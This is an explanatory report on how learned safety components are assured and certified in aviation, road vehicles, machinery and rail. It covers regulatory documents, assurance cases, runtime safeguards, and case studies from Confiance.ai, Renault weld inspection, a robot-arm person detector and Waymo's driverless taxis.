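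One of the harder objectives is to set a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data. Suppose a team wants to know the miss rate to within 2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. The team needs about 9,500 independent images, according to Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used for the No Entry signs. EASA's research project MLEAP studied such guarantees, and EASA reports that it also produced a development pipeline for applying the W-shaped process.

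### Which functions EASA will consider

Aircraft developers assign each item a development assurance level according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. EASA will initially accept learned components only up to level C, or level D if they learned from unlabelled data, because there is little operating experience so far and no agreed way yet to meet some of the most demanding objectives at the higher levels.

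The effect of this limit on the landing aid depends on the aircraft. The aid's worst failures are classed as hazardous, which on an airliner normally means level B, so EASA would not consider it. The more lenient rules for small aircraft normally require only level C for the same class of failure on a light single-engined aircraft.

EASA also classifies applications by how much authority the AI has. At level 1, the AI assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At level 2, it can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. The landing aid belongs to level 1 because the pilot flies the aircraft. Issue 02 of the guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 for comment. It adds level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning,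 in which a model learns by trial and error.

### Aviation rules and standards in draft

Issue 02 is not binding, and following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that sets out what a particular project has to show. This lets companies apply before general rules exist.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply these general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

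The matching industry standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, which write standards for the aviation industry, is late. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. An older EUROCAE listing gave a target date of the end of 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and the supporting information and worked use cases planned for June 2027. SAE's first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments, which may explain some of the delay.

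The August 2025 draft covers models that learn from labelled data and stay fixed in service, up to level C on aircraft. For some ground-based air traffic control systems, which have their own assurance scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's Issue 02 accepts. A developer working at that higher level could therefore follow the draft and still have no way to get the system approved.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to start from individual products. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning rules out relying on traditional design assurance, though the agency's 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they work. For anything new, the applicant and the FAA agree on the evidence in an "issue paper". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than the finished model. The agency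 expects measurements of the model's error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The committee behind ED-324 also describes its draft as performance-based, so the two approaches may be closer than they sound. If a difference remains, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same component.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. But a pedestrian detector can cause an accident without any malfunction, for example when low sun degrades the camera image. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. Manufacturers following it look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce the risk from both known and undiscovered conditions.

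Suppose a detector misses a child in a pushchair. ISO 26262 offers little help because nothing has broken. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer would record pushchairs as a triggering condition and improve the function, but the standard gives little detail on how to do this for a component that learns from examples. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds that detail. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component, then uses them to derive requirements for its data, so the dataset has to contain pushchairs. Much like a product, the dataset has its own specification, checks and maintenance. The document also covers the choice of architecture, testing, training tools and measures in operation, and the results go into an assurance argument. It leaves the manufacturer to decide what miss rate is acceptable.

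PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must later convert into one or withdraw. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but a car maker can require it in a supplier's contract.

Some binding rules apply to the finished vehicle, whatever technology it uses. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer declares the conditions for use, in effect the ODD, and the system must detect when they no longer hold and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation sets no specific requirements for a neural network that detects the ODD exit.

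### Machinery and process plants

Machine builders and chemical plants rely on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and on standards derived from it. IEC 61508 was written with conventional software in mind, and at all but the lowest of its four integrity levels it recommends against using AI to correct faults. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, describes how AI could still be part of a safe system. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

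The report classifies AI by technique and by use. Some techniques are simple enough for existing safety standards. Others need additional methods to make up for what cannot be checked under those standards, and for some, no known methods are sufficient. The uses range from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on one.

Between these extremes are uses where AI affects safety indirectly. Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a chemical reactor, and a conventional device shuts off the heating if the reactor gets too hot. The device fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the previous controller let the reactor overheat once in ten years, a dangerous failure would occur about once in 10,000 years. If the neural network lets it overheat once a year, a dangerous failure would occur about once in 1,000 years, ten times as often, even though the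 shut-off device is as reliable as before.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in 2025, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Once the requirements are in place, a company can claim to meet them, which it cannot do with a report that has none. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether this includes a network that stops learning before delivery is open to dispute.

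### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI safety component is "high-risk" if the product it belongs to falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside assessment. Its provider must then manage risks throughout the component's life, use sufficiently representative data, and keep technical documentation and automatic logs. The provider must also explain the component's limits to users, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, though the Act does not specify what error rate is appropriate.

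These duties do not apply directly to aircraft, cars, trains or ships. Instead, the EU must take the requirements into account when it writes the rules for each of these sectors, as EASA is doing with its November 2025 proposal.

The duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus of 2026, a law amending the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to AI safety components in the management of water or electricity supplies because the Act lists such uses separately.

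A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. No harmonised standards existed for the high-risk duties when the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, which was a main reason for the proposal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. Without such a standard, a provider has to convince an assessor of what "sufficiently representative" means for its own data.

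### The documents compared

| Sector | Document | Status | Binding? | ODD and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024; Issue 03 proposed June 2026 | No, but EASA can apply it to single projects | ODD for the component; data recording to monitor safety in service |
| Aviation, EU | EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed November 2025; responses to comments pending in September 2026 | Not yet | General requirements for AI assurance; details for each area to follow |
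| Aviation, international | ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft; target 31 December 2026 | No | Requirements for data; the model stays fixed in service |
| Aviation, US | FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | No; the FAA agrees on evidence project by project | The FAA wants data that cover the valid inputs |
| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | No | Data requirements derived from safety requirements; measures in operation |
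| Cars | UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Yes, for approval of the systems it covers | Declared conditions of use; the system must detect when they end |
| Railways | DIN DKE SPEC 99004 | Published 2025 | No | Life cycle for the ODD, including how to detect its limits |
| Machinery, process plants | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; successor in development in 2025 | No | Conventional functions that supervise the AI |
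| Several | EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes; through sector rules for aircraft, cars, trains and ships | No ODD by name, but data must suit the setting of use; logs and monitoring after sale |

### Assurance cases and checklists

A checklist for the runway detector might include an item on whether the training data cover the ODD. A team with images of 22 runways from every permitted distance and angle might tick that box. For an assurance case, the team has to write down the claim that these images are sufficient, the evidence for it, and why the evidence supports it. A reviewer can then ask why 22 runways should represent all the others. The team may reply that runway markings follow international rules, which is a fair answer for the markings but does not cover the fields and roads around the runways.

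AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how to build a safety case for a learned component. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a staged process. At each of the six stages, the team produces evidence and fits it into a template for that part of the argument.

For the landing aid, the team would first describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirement that the detector must help meet, such as a maximum error in the displayed runway position. In the second stage, it would turn this into measurable requirements for the network, perhaps that the edges of the box must lie within a few pixels of the true ones. In the third, it would argue that its image data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explain any gaps. In the fourth, it would justify its choice of network and training method, and in the fifth, it would test the network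 on data that the developers have not used. The last stage covers deploying the network in the aircraft, including what happens when it is wrong or when an assumption about its surroundings no longer holds. A failed test at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one.

An assurance case suits AI components because no single checklist can cover every kind of task and dataset. But it takes more skill to review than a checklist, and reviewers can miss weak evidence when the argument is well written. After a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A checklist is better for making sure that nobody forgets a routine item, so many teams use both.

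### Certifying the component or its safeguard

Engineers disagree about whether a safety argument should rely on the learned component. EASA's learning assurance and ED-324 are based on the assumption that it can, if the component's developers produce enough evidence. Other engineers would build the argument on a conventional safeguard and assume that the component may fail at any time.

The UK's military regulator leans towards safeguards around the AI component. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends designing systems to depend less on the AI, for example by adding traditionally engineered safety monitors. It also recommends fixed models and a defined ODD. It lists AMLAS and EASA's guidance as useful sources, so it does not reject evidence about the component itself. Tan describes a similar proposal by Bloomfield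 and Rushby, in which a strongly assured guard checks a weakly assured component while it runs, or a second component of a different kind backs it up.

Engineers can specify a safeguard, test it and certify it under existing standards. They can also retrain the network without rebuilding the whole safety argument, as long as the argument makes no assumption about how often the network fails. The reactor example shows that this condition is easy to miss, because the safeguard has to act more often when the network is worse.

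The difficulty is finding a conventional function that can recognise a dangerous output. This is easy for software that recommends a cruising height, since a few comparisons can reject any height the aircraft cannot reach. Checking the runway detector against satellite navigation will miss some dangerous errors unless satellite navigation is accurate enough to catch them all, in which case the pilot could use it directly and would hardly need the camera. In a car, a simple safeguard could brake for any solid object that a laser scanner finds ahead. It would stop for pedestrians the network had missed, but also for some harmless objects.

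Certifying the component itself makes sense where no such safeguard exists. The learned function can then contribute to safety, instead of just being prevented from doing harm, and the authority examines the part that performs the difficult task. However, the developer has to produce a large amount of evidence, and much of it again after retraining. In European aviation, this kind of certification is also limited to level C for now. Even a carefully documented development process does not show how often the component will fail.

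Most products will probably combine the two approaches. EASA allows extra measures to reduce the risk that remains when an applicant cannot fully explain a network. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on an industry panel where an engineer from the air-taxi company Joby wanted hardware and software around each learned module to detect faults and switch to a safe mode. Joby used machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software, all in navigation and perception, and these are also the functions for which a conventional safeguard is hardest to build.

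### Voluntary certificates

Companies can also obtain certificates that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and certification bodies audit companies against it. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and DAkkS in Germany, check that these certification bodies are competent and impartial.

Accreditation rules distinguish certifying an organisation's management from certifying a product. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit management systems, prohibits a certified company from using the certificate's mark in a way that suggests its products conform. If the maker of a runway detector has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a buyer knows that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not how often the detector misses a runway.

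Certifying the detector itself takes requirements that a product can pass or fail, and few of these exist yet for learned safety components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case. In shipping, Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) covers the assessment of learned systems and includes example risk assessments, but it is a guidance note.

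### What authorities have approved

In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. The leading candidates were two camera systems from Daedalean that detect other aircraft. The company was seeking level C approval for both from EASA and the FAA, according to sponsored content in AIN (2025). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its recent work to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, listing guidance, research and a proposal for rules, but no approved product. This is only weak evidence that there was none, though EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval.

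Collins Aerospace has come close to certification with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA agreed in an issue paper on how the company could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. But agreement on the method comes before approval of a product. The function is also only at level D, because the pilot can ignore a poor recommendation, so it can hardly be called safety-critical.

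Outside aviation, authorities have approved products with learned components for functions that affect safety. In December 2021, Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157. The system uses neural networks for perception and could drive on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The authority approved the driving function as a whole, based on documents, an audit, and track and road tests, and did not certify the networks separately.

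A more direct example is IDx-DR, software that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides without a doctor whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which the software found about 87 per cent of those with the disease and cleared about 90 per cent of those without it. Missing 13 per cent of cases would be unacceptable in a system that brakes for pedestrians, but a patient missed at one annual screening may be caught at the next. A trial of this size was enough because the disease is fairly common among people with diabetes and specialists could establish who had it.

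In a comparable case from airport security, SeeTrue AI (2026) announced that its software for finding prohibited items in baggage scans had received certification from the European Civil Aviation Conference after a full testing process. The announcement comes from the vendor, and the software protects against attackers rather than technical failures. Testers can pack as many bags with prohibited items as they need, so certification by testing is more practical here than for emergency landings, which nobody can stage by the thousand.

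## Case reports: from proof of concept to a system in service

The authorities that approved Drive Pilot and IDx-DR examined finished products. Engineers report that most AI components never become finished products, and case reports on single projects show some of the reasons.

### What a prototype leaves out

A small team can build a proof of concept within months with borrowed images, an office computer and a developer who restarts the program when it crashes, but a product has to work for years without that developer.

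Three institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation have published a white paper on this gap. Its operating scenarios range from a "proof of concept" to an "external, critical deployment environment", which could be a customer's plant or aircraft. According to Fraunhofer IOSB's *AI beyond the prototype*, the white paper sorts the requirements for long-term operation into six categories. The table applies these categories to the runway detector, with made-up entries for the two scenarios quoted above.

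| Category | Proof of concept | In a customer's aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | Engineers look at the results after the flight | The pilot sees the runway position during the approach and may act on it |
| Performance | Finds most runways in a set of test images | Meets a limit on missed and misplaced runways throughout the operational design domain (ODD) |
| Monitoring and maintenance | The developer notices strange results | A runtime monitor blanks the display, and someone collects crews' reports and decides when to retrain |
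| Integration and deployment | Runs on an office computer | Runs fast enough on the aircraft's computer, with the aircraft's own camera |
| Acceptance | The project team finds the results promising | Pilots know what a blank display means and still use the aid after a false alarm |
| Regulatory compliance | None needed | An authority accepts the assurance case |

Only the performance row is mainly about the network. This fits the 2024 manufacturing survey, in which far more respondents named deployment and operation as challenging than named design. Constanze Hasterok of Fraunhofer IOSB advises teams to anticipate operational requirements while they are still developing the model. Otherwise, a team could spend its testing budget on a network that is too large for the aircraft's computer.

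Data management also changes when a prototype goes into service. A prototype team can keep its images in a folder, but if a crew reports a missed runway five years later, the manufacturer needs to know which images trained the version in that aircraft, who labelled them and which ODD they were meant to cover. The white paper therefore includes versioning of data, models and whole systems.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. For *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) interviewed 11 practitioners from nine software companies about collaboration problems. It was often unclear who should test the complete system, and practitioners also lacked a plan for retiring or replacing it. Wu concludes that the V-model would help with several such problems because it assigns tests to each level of the system, though it takes extra effort. The participants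 were recruited through personal contacts and built ordinary software. Unclear responsibility is probably at least as serious a problem for a runway detector, where one company may train the network, another build it into the aircraft and a third operate the aircraft.

Thales, a French maker of aviation and defence electronics, gave its own account of the missing steps in *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, published in January 2026. Engineers first describe all foreseeable operating conditions of the whole system, including rare events and dangerous sequences, which the company admits "shakes up the habits of AI researchers or engineers". The team then writes the component's ODD by working down from the system's conditions and up from the data.

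The safety analysis may then limit the algorithm's worst credible error, which is stricter than limiting its average error. The rest of the process has the same W shape as EASA's learning assurance. Engineers also measure the algorithm's longest running time and the memory and power it needs on the product's hardware. Thales describes how its teams should work but doesn't report how well any of its products performs.

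### The Confiance.ai programme

In 2021, 13 French companies and research organisations started Confiance.ai, a four-year programme with a budget of €45 million. The founders included Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and the car-parts maker Valeo. According to a 2022 report by the French trade site ActuIA, interviews with the industrial partners confirmed that they were interested in AI but much more hesitant to adopt it. Their main concern was that they had no reliable and efficient design framework.

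Car engineers in Sweden made the same complaint at about that time. The partners' complaint should be read with some caution, because they had joined a programme set up to build such a framework. ActuIA does not give the number of interviews or the questions.

The partners supplied 11 industrial problems, later 13, on which researchers could try out methods. Mangeant (2025), the programme's former president, reports in *Stratégies d’industrialisation de l’IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* that the final results also included more than 130 guides and over 50 software components. The use cases ranged from automatic landing and object detection for cars to predicting equipment failures. One analysed opinions on social media, so not every "critical" application put lives at stake.

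The programme's method covers the whole life of a component, from its intended purpose to its operation, and the tools support individual steps. MOODD, for example, alters images to find which ODD conditions make a model perform worse. AIMOS tests whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, without needing the correct outputs. A collision-avoidance network, for instance, should advise mirror-image turns for a drone approaching from the left and one approaching at the same angle from the right. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports a test of 45 such networks from Airbus. Forty-two were consistent more than 95 per cent of the time, and the other three only 60 to 70 per cent. A network that gives equally bad advice on both sides would pass, but the test is an easy way to find the three that need attention.

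The number of tools fell. In 2022, the partners were designing more than 100 software components. By March 2024, they offered just over 60 evaluated components, about half of them developed within the programme, and the 2025 summaries mention about 50. The counts may use different definitions, and dropping a weak tool is sensible, but tools can get stuck as prototypes just as products can.

It is harder to find out which use cases reached service. When ActuIA reported a "successful deployment" in 2022, it meant that partners had installed the tools in their engineering departments. Safran, for instance, had put them on one of its own servers and planned to try them on an internal problem. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* gives three results from March 2024:

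- Air Liquide, which sells industrial gases, improved a camera system that counts gas bottles for its inventory. Software removed raindrops and snowflakes from the images and made night scenes look like day, and precision rose above 98 per cent without retraining.
- Thales checked and improved a model that finds objects in aerial photographs. The results were first steps towards using a learned component in a critical system.
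- Renault evaluated a system that inspects welds on vehicle frames, the first complete trial of the method.

Air Liquide's counter seems closest to daily use, but a wrong count costs money and is unlikely to injure anyone. The programme's summaries from 2024 and 2025 describe tests and validation but name no safety-critical component that went into service.

The programme ended in September 2024, leaving its tools in need of a maintainer. A year later, former partners and others founded a non-profit association in Brussels that publishes new versions of the tools and helps companies use them. ActuIA also lists a master's degree, compliance tools from Airbus Protect, services from the IT company Sopra Steria and a planned start-up. These may get the methods into more products, but they are evidence of demand for advice, not of dependable components.

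### Inspecting welds at Renault

The weld case is the best documented of the 13. Cameras on Renault's production lines photograph the welds that hold a car's body together, and an operator checks them. The company wants a network to approve most of the good welds so that the operator can concentrate on the rest. Engineers had already shown this was feasible, but quality managers were reluctant to use a network where an operator was doing the inspection, particularly for critical welds.

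The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection* specifies a network that gives each weld one of three labels. "OK" means that the weld is good, "KO" that it has a defect, and "unknown" that the network is uncertain or the image lies outside the ODD. The operator checks every weld labelled KO or unknown. The dangerous mistake is therefore to label a defective weld OK, because nobody then checks it.

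The Alstom engineers used the ODD of this case as their example. In the specification, blur from the line's vibration "can be variable", which gives a monitor no limit to check. The brightness limits, 60 and 140, are in lumens, which measure the light a lamp gives out, but the software measures the brightness of an image. The rotation limit is 10 degrees either way, whereas *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives 30. If one team collected images for 10 degrees and another set its monitor to 30, the monitor would accept a weld rotated by 20 degrees, although nobody had designed the network for that angle.

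The full dataset has about 114,000 photographs of 12 types of seam. Roughly 1,600 of the photographs, or 1.4 per cent, show defects. The foundation's page gives two slightly different totals, and the numbers of images at each resolution add up to a third total. These differences hardly matter for training, but an assessor would want to know exactly which images the evidence refers to.

A missed defect costs far more than an unnecessary look by the operator. If p is the probability that a weld is defective, approving it without a check is worthwhile only if

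p × (cost of a missed defect) < (cost of a manual check)

If a missed defect costs 1,000 times as much as a check, the network should approve a weld only when the probability of a defect is below 0.1 per cent. An average weld in the dataset has a probability of 1.4 per cent, so the photograph has to provide enough evidence to reduce this by a factor of 14. For a more critical seam, where a missed defect might cost ten times as much, the factor would be 140. The calculation also requires calibrated probabilities, and a network's confidence scores are often poorly calibrated.

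Chen and Zeng, in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, combine this kind of cost calculation with conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from examples instead of trusting the network's score. In a simple version, engineers hold back some defective welds and record how good each one looks to the network. They then approve a new weld only if it looks better than every one of these defects. If new defects come from the same source as the n old ones, the chance that the next defective weld gets approved is at most

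1 / (n + 1)

With 500 examples, this is 0.2 per cent, averaged over all the sets of 500 that the engineers might have collected. To be 95 per cent confident in the threshold from one particular set, they have to allow for about 0.6 per cent. They also have far fewer examples for each seam. Dividing 1,600 defects among 12 types leaves about 133 each, which gives 0.7 per cent on average and 2.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

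If the set contains a single defective weld that looks perfect in its photograph, or a single good weld mislabelled as defective, a strict threshold rises so far that the operator has to check nearly everything. Both experts and operators labelled Renault's images, so the quality of their labels affects how much work the system can save.

In 2025, the programme's successors turned the case into a public competition, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*. Participants received 22,851 images of three types of seam, including 500 with defects. The organisers scored each entry on the cost of its mistakes, handling of uncertainty, robustness to blur and rotation, ability to recognise images outside the ODD, and explanations. They combined these scores into a single trust score, which rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's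 *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025).

*ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* illustrates why evaluations should measure more than accuracy. Two of the organisers' example solutions use the same base model and get identical scores for performance and generalisation, but the one with added checks for uncertainty, unusual images and drift scores much higher on the other criteria. In a factory, that version would send more of its doubtful cases to the operator.

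The rise to 85 is harder to interpret. An entry can gain points for good explanations without missing fewer defects, which is what a quality manager cares about most. Participants could also see their scores and adjust their submissions, so the best entries may have adapted to the organisers' test as well as to welds. A better measure for a decision at Renault would be the number of defects missed in a month of new production, compared with the number operators miss now. The programme attributes inconsistent inspections to human error but does not publish the operators' miss rate.

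According to CEA-List, Renault was also planning to use the AIMOS tool in its quality control. The tool ranked several weld-inspection models by how stable their answers remained as the images became more blurred. Planning to adopt a testing tool is a smaller step than letting the network approve welds. According to the competition's 2025 description, a human operator still inspected the welds "due to the legal dimension related to user safety".

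### Stopping a robot arm for people

A factory can protect its workers from a robot arm with a cage, a light barrier or a low arm speed, but all of these limit production. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues developed a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). They tested it at Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems, in a laboratory set up like a production hall, where people walk about freely, sometimes carrying boxes, and automated vehicles transport goods. The arm should stop for people but keep working when a vehicle passes, because a collision between two machines does not count as a safety hazard in this study.

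Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so one may capture a person whom another misses. A publicly available type of neural network looks for people and vehicles, and a conventional program looks for movement as a fallback for people the network does not recognise.

The ODD follows the structure of a British specification for automated driving, with entries for the environment, moving objects and the hall. Each entry has limits and a line for assumptions. For example, the limits are 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for arm and leg movements, and the stated assumption is that they hold for everyone the system protects. Engineers in the Swedish interviews complained that colleagues did not record their assumptions, and this format requires a team to do so. It also helps a reviewer see what the ODD leaves out, such as a worker who runs.

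The top-level requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. From this, the team derived the requirement that the network's rate of missed people be "sufficiently low", and used a machinery standard to set the limit at fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Pai worked out a permitted miss rate for aircraft signs before measuring anything. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive a definite performance requirement for such a model at the start, so they measured the network first and then looked for a way to meet the target.

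The test set contained 2,520 frames in which people had been marked 7,532 times. The network missed 1,897 of them, or about 25 per cent. To reduce this, the team proposes combining several consecutive frames, so that the system fails only if the network misses a person in all of them:

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, which gives n ≥ 9

Kurzidem and colleagues state that nine frames are enough only if the misses are independent and the network has no systematic weaknesses. Their own results show such weaknesses. The network has trouble detecting people who crouch to tie a shoe, are hidden behind a box they are carrying, or wear unusual clothing such as fire-protection suits. If someone takes five seconds to tie a shoe, the network may miss them in every frame.

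The formula also compares different units, since the left side is the probability of missing a person in one group of nine frames and the right side is a number of failures per hour. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If a worker were always in view and the misses really were independent, the system would miss that worker in all nine frames of about one group in 245,000, or about once every 61 hours. The limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. To meet that limit under the same assumptions, the team would need groups of 15 frames. Most misses would not lead to an accident, because the arm also has to be moving towards the worker, but the argument would have to include an estimate of how often the arm does so.

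Longer groups delay the stop in the worst case. Fifteen frames take 1.5 seconds, and a person walking at the ODD's maximum speed covers 2.4 metres in that time. When the person comes into view, the arm would have to be at least that far away, plus an allowance for its own movement and braking.

Other features of the test make the 25 per cent look worse than it is. The team deliberately collected difficult scenes, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Each frame also contains about three marked people on average, and the arm has to stop if the system detects any one of them. A worker alone in the hall is therefore the hardest case, so a separate miss rate for single workers would be more useful than the overall figure.

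The motion detector could help with the person tying a shoe, whose hands are moving, but vehicles and the arm itself also move. If the fallback stops the arm for all movement, it will stop for every passing vehicle, which the system was supposed to avoid. If it ignores movement that the network attributes to a vehicle, neither the network nor the motion detector will protect a person whom the network mistakes for a vehicle. Someone lying unconscious on the floor does not trigger the motion detector, and the network may not recognise them either. The study does not explain how the two results are combined, and gives no rate of false stops. A network that wrongly reported a person in one frame out of 1,000 would stop the arm every 100 seconds on average.

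Kurzidem and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready. They leave testing their countermeasures to another round of development, and their study did not cover monitoring after installation. They also point out that industrial automation has no standard way of describing an ODD. If another round still misses the target, their process allows them to renegotiate the requirement with the people who set it, for instance by agreeing to run the arm more slowly whenever someone might be in the hall.

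### What projects publish about themselves

Such an open account of a weak result is unusual. A research institute can publish a 25 per cent miss rate as a step in a method, but a manufacturer would worry about how customers and lawyers might react. After a prototype is abandoned, there is seldom anyone left with the time or budget to write about it.

This can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose 100 prototypes lead to ten products in service. If eight of the ten successful teams publish a report and five of the other 90 do, eight of the 13 published reports will describe successes. The success rate will appear to be 62 per cent, although it is actually 10 per cent. Commonly quoted failure rates for AI pilots cannot correct this, because most of them concern office software and count a project as failed if it does not save money.

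Reports can also stop before the outcome is clear. After several years of publications on methods for inspecting Renault's welds, an outsider still cannot tell whether the company has dropped the idea, postponed it or quietly introduced it on a few less critical seams. Publicly funded projects announce their aims more reliably than their results. DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy*, for example, presents Safe AI Engineering, a German project with 24 partners and €34.5 million that will test its methods on pedestrian detection, first in static scenes and then in complex traffic. An earlier project, safe.trAIn, worked on safety evidence for driverless regional trains. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues, who were connected with that project, proposed an automated process that keeps checking a learned component while it is in operation. In 2026, the Alstom engineers still listed such a process among the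 things railways needed.

SMIRK is a simulated emergency braking system that stops a car for pedestrians. A radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify it as a pedestrian or not, and a monitor rejects unusual images. Outsiders can inspect all of SMIRK, which is not possible with most such systems. Markus Borg and colleagues published the software with a complete safety case, based on the AMLAS method, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023). The safety case covers only a deliberately small ODD and simulated images, so it would not justify fitting SMIRK to a real car. But a team new to safety cases can study a complete example and look for mistakes in it.

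Case reports are good evidence that a problem can occur, and they show how one team dealt with it. Readers can learn little from them about how often the problem occurs. Estimating that would require a list of all projects, drawn up before anyone knew how they would end.

### Driverless taxis on public roads

Driverless taxis are easier to study because they operate in public, where people can film them and complain to authorities. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver in the car. Two events in December 2025 show what can still go wrong once a system is in service.

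American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop sign is extended, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses about 20 times since the start of the school year. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had already opened an investigation after a similar event in Atlanta. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which for this kind of fault means a software update without a garage visit.

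School buses on city streets are an ordinary part of the domain in which these cars operate, so no ODD monitor would have raised an alarm. The cars did not hit anyone in the reported cases, and nothing indicated a mistake to their software. This is the silent failure that practitioners ranked first in the survey of 30. It was found here only because cameras on the buses recorded the violations.

Waymo had installed the update in November, before filing the recall, but the district reported further violations afterwards. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own investigation in January 2026. A software update reaches thousands of cars within days, much faster than a physical repair could. An incomplete update spreads just as fast, so the manufacturer needs evidence that an update works before releasing it and a way to check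 it afterwards.

On 20 December, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to a large part of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone has to stop, and the company said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. In some cases, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes. So many requests arrived at once that employees answered late, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it the next day.

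Such a safeguard can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Eight or nine employees working without a break could answer all the requests. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the company needs more than 80 employees. With the original staff, the queue grows until cars stop sending requests or leave the road.

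A single car could handle a dark traffic light, and a test with one car would probably have gone well. The failure happened because many cars needed the same remote staff at the same time. An ODD that lists conditions for a single vehicle does not cover this, and neither does a failure rate per trip that assumes trips are independent. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. That reduces the load on the remote staff but also removes some human checks, so the company has to show that the cars' own decisions at dark junctions are good enough without those checks.
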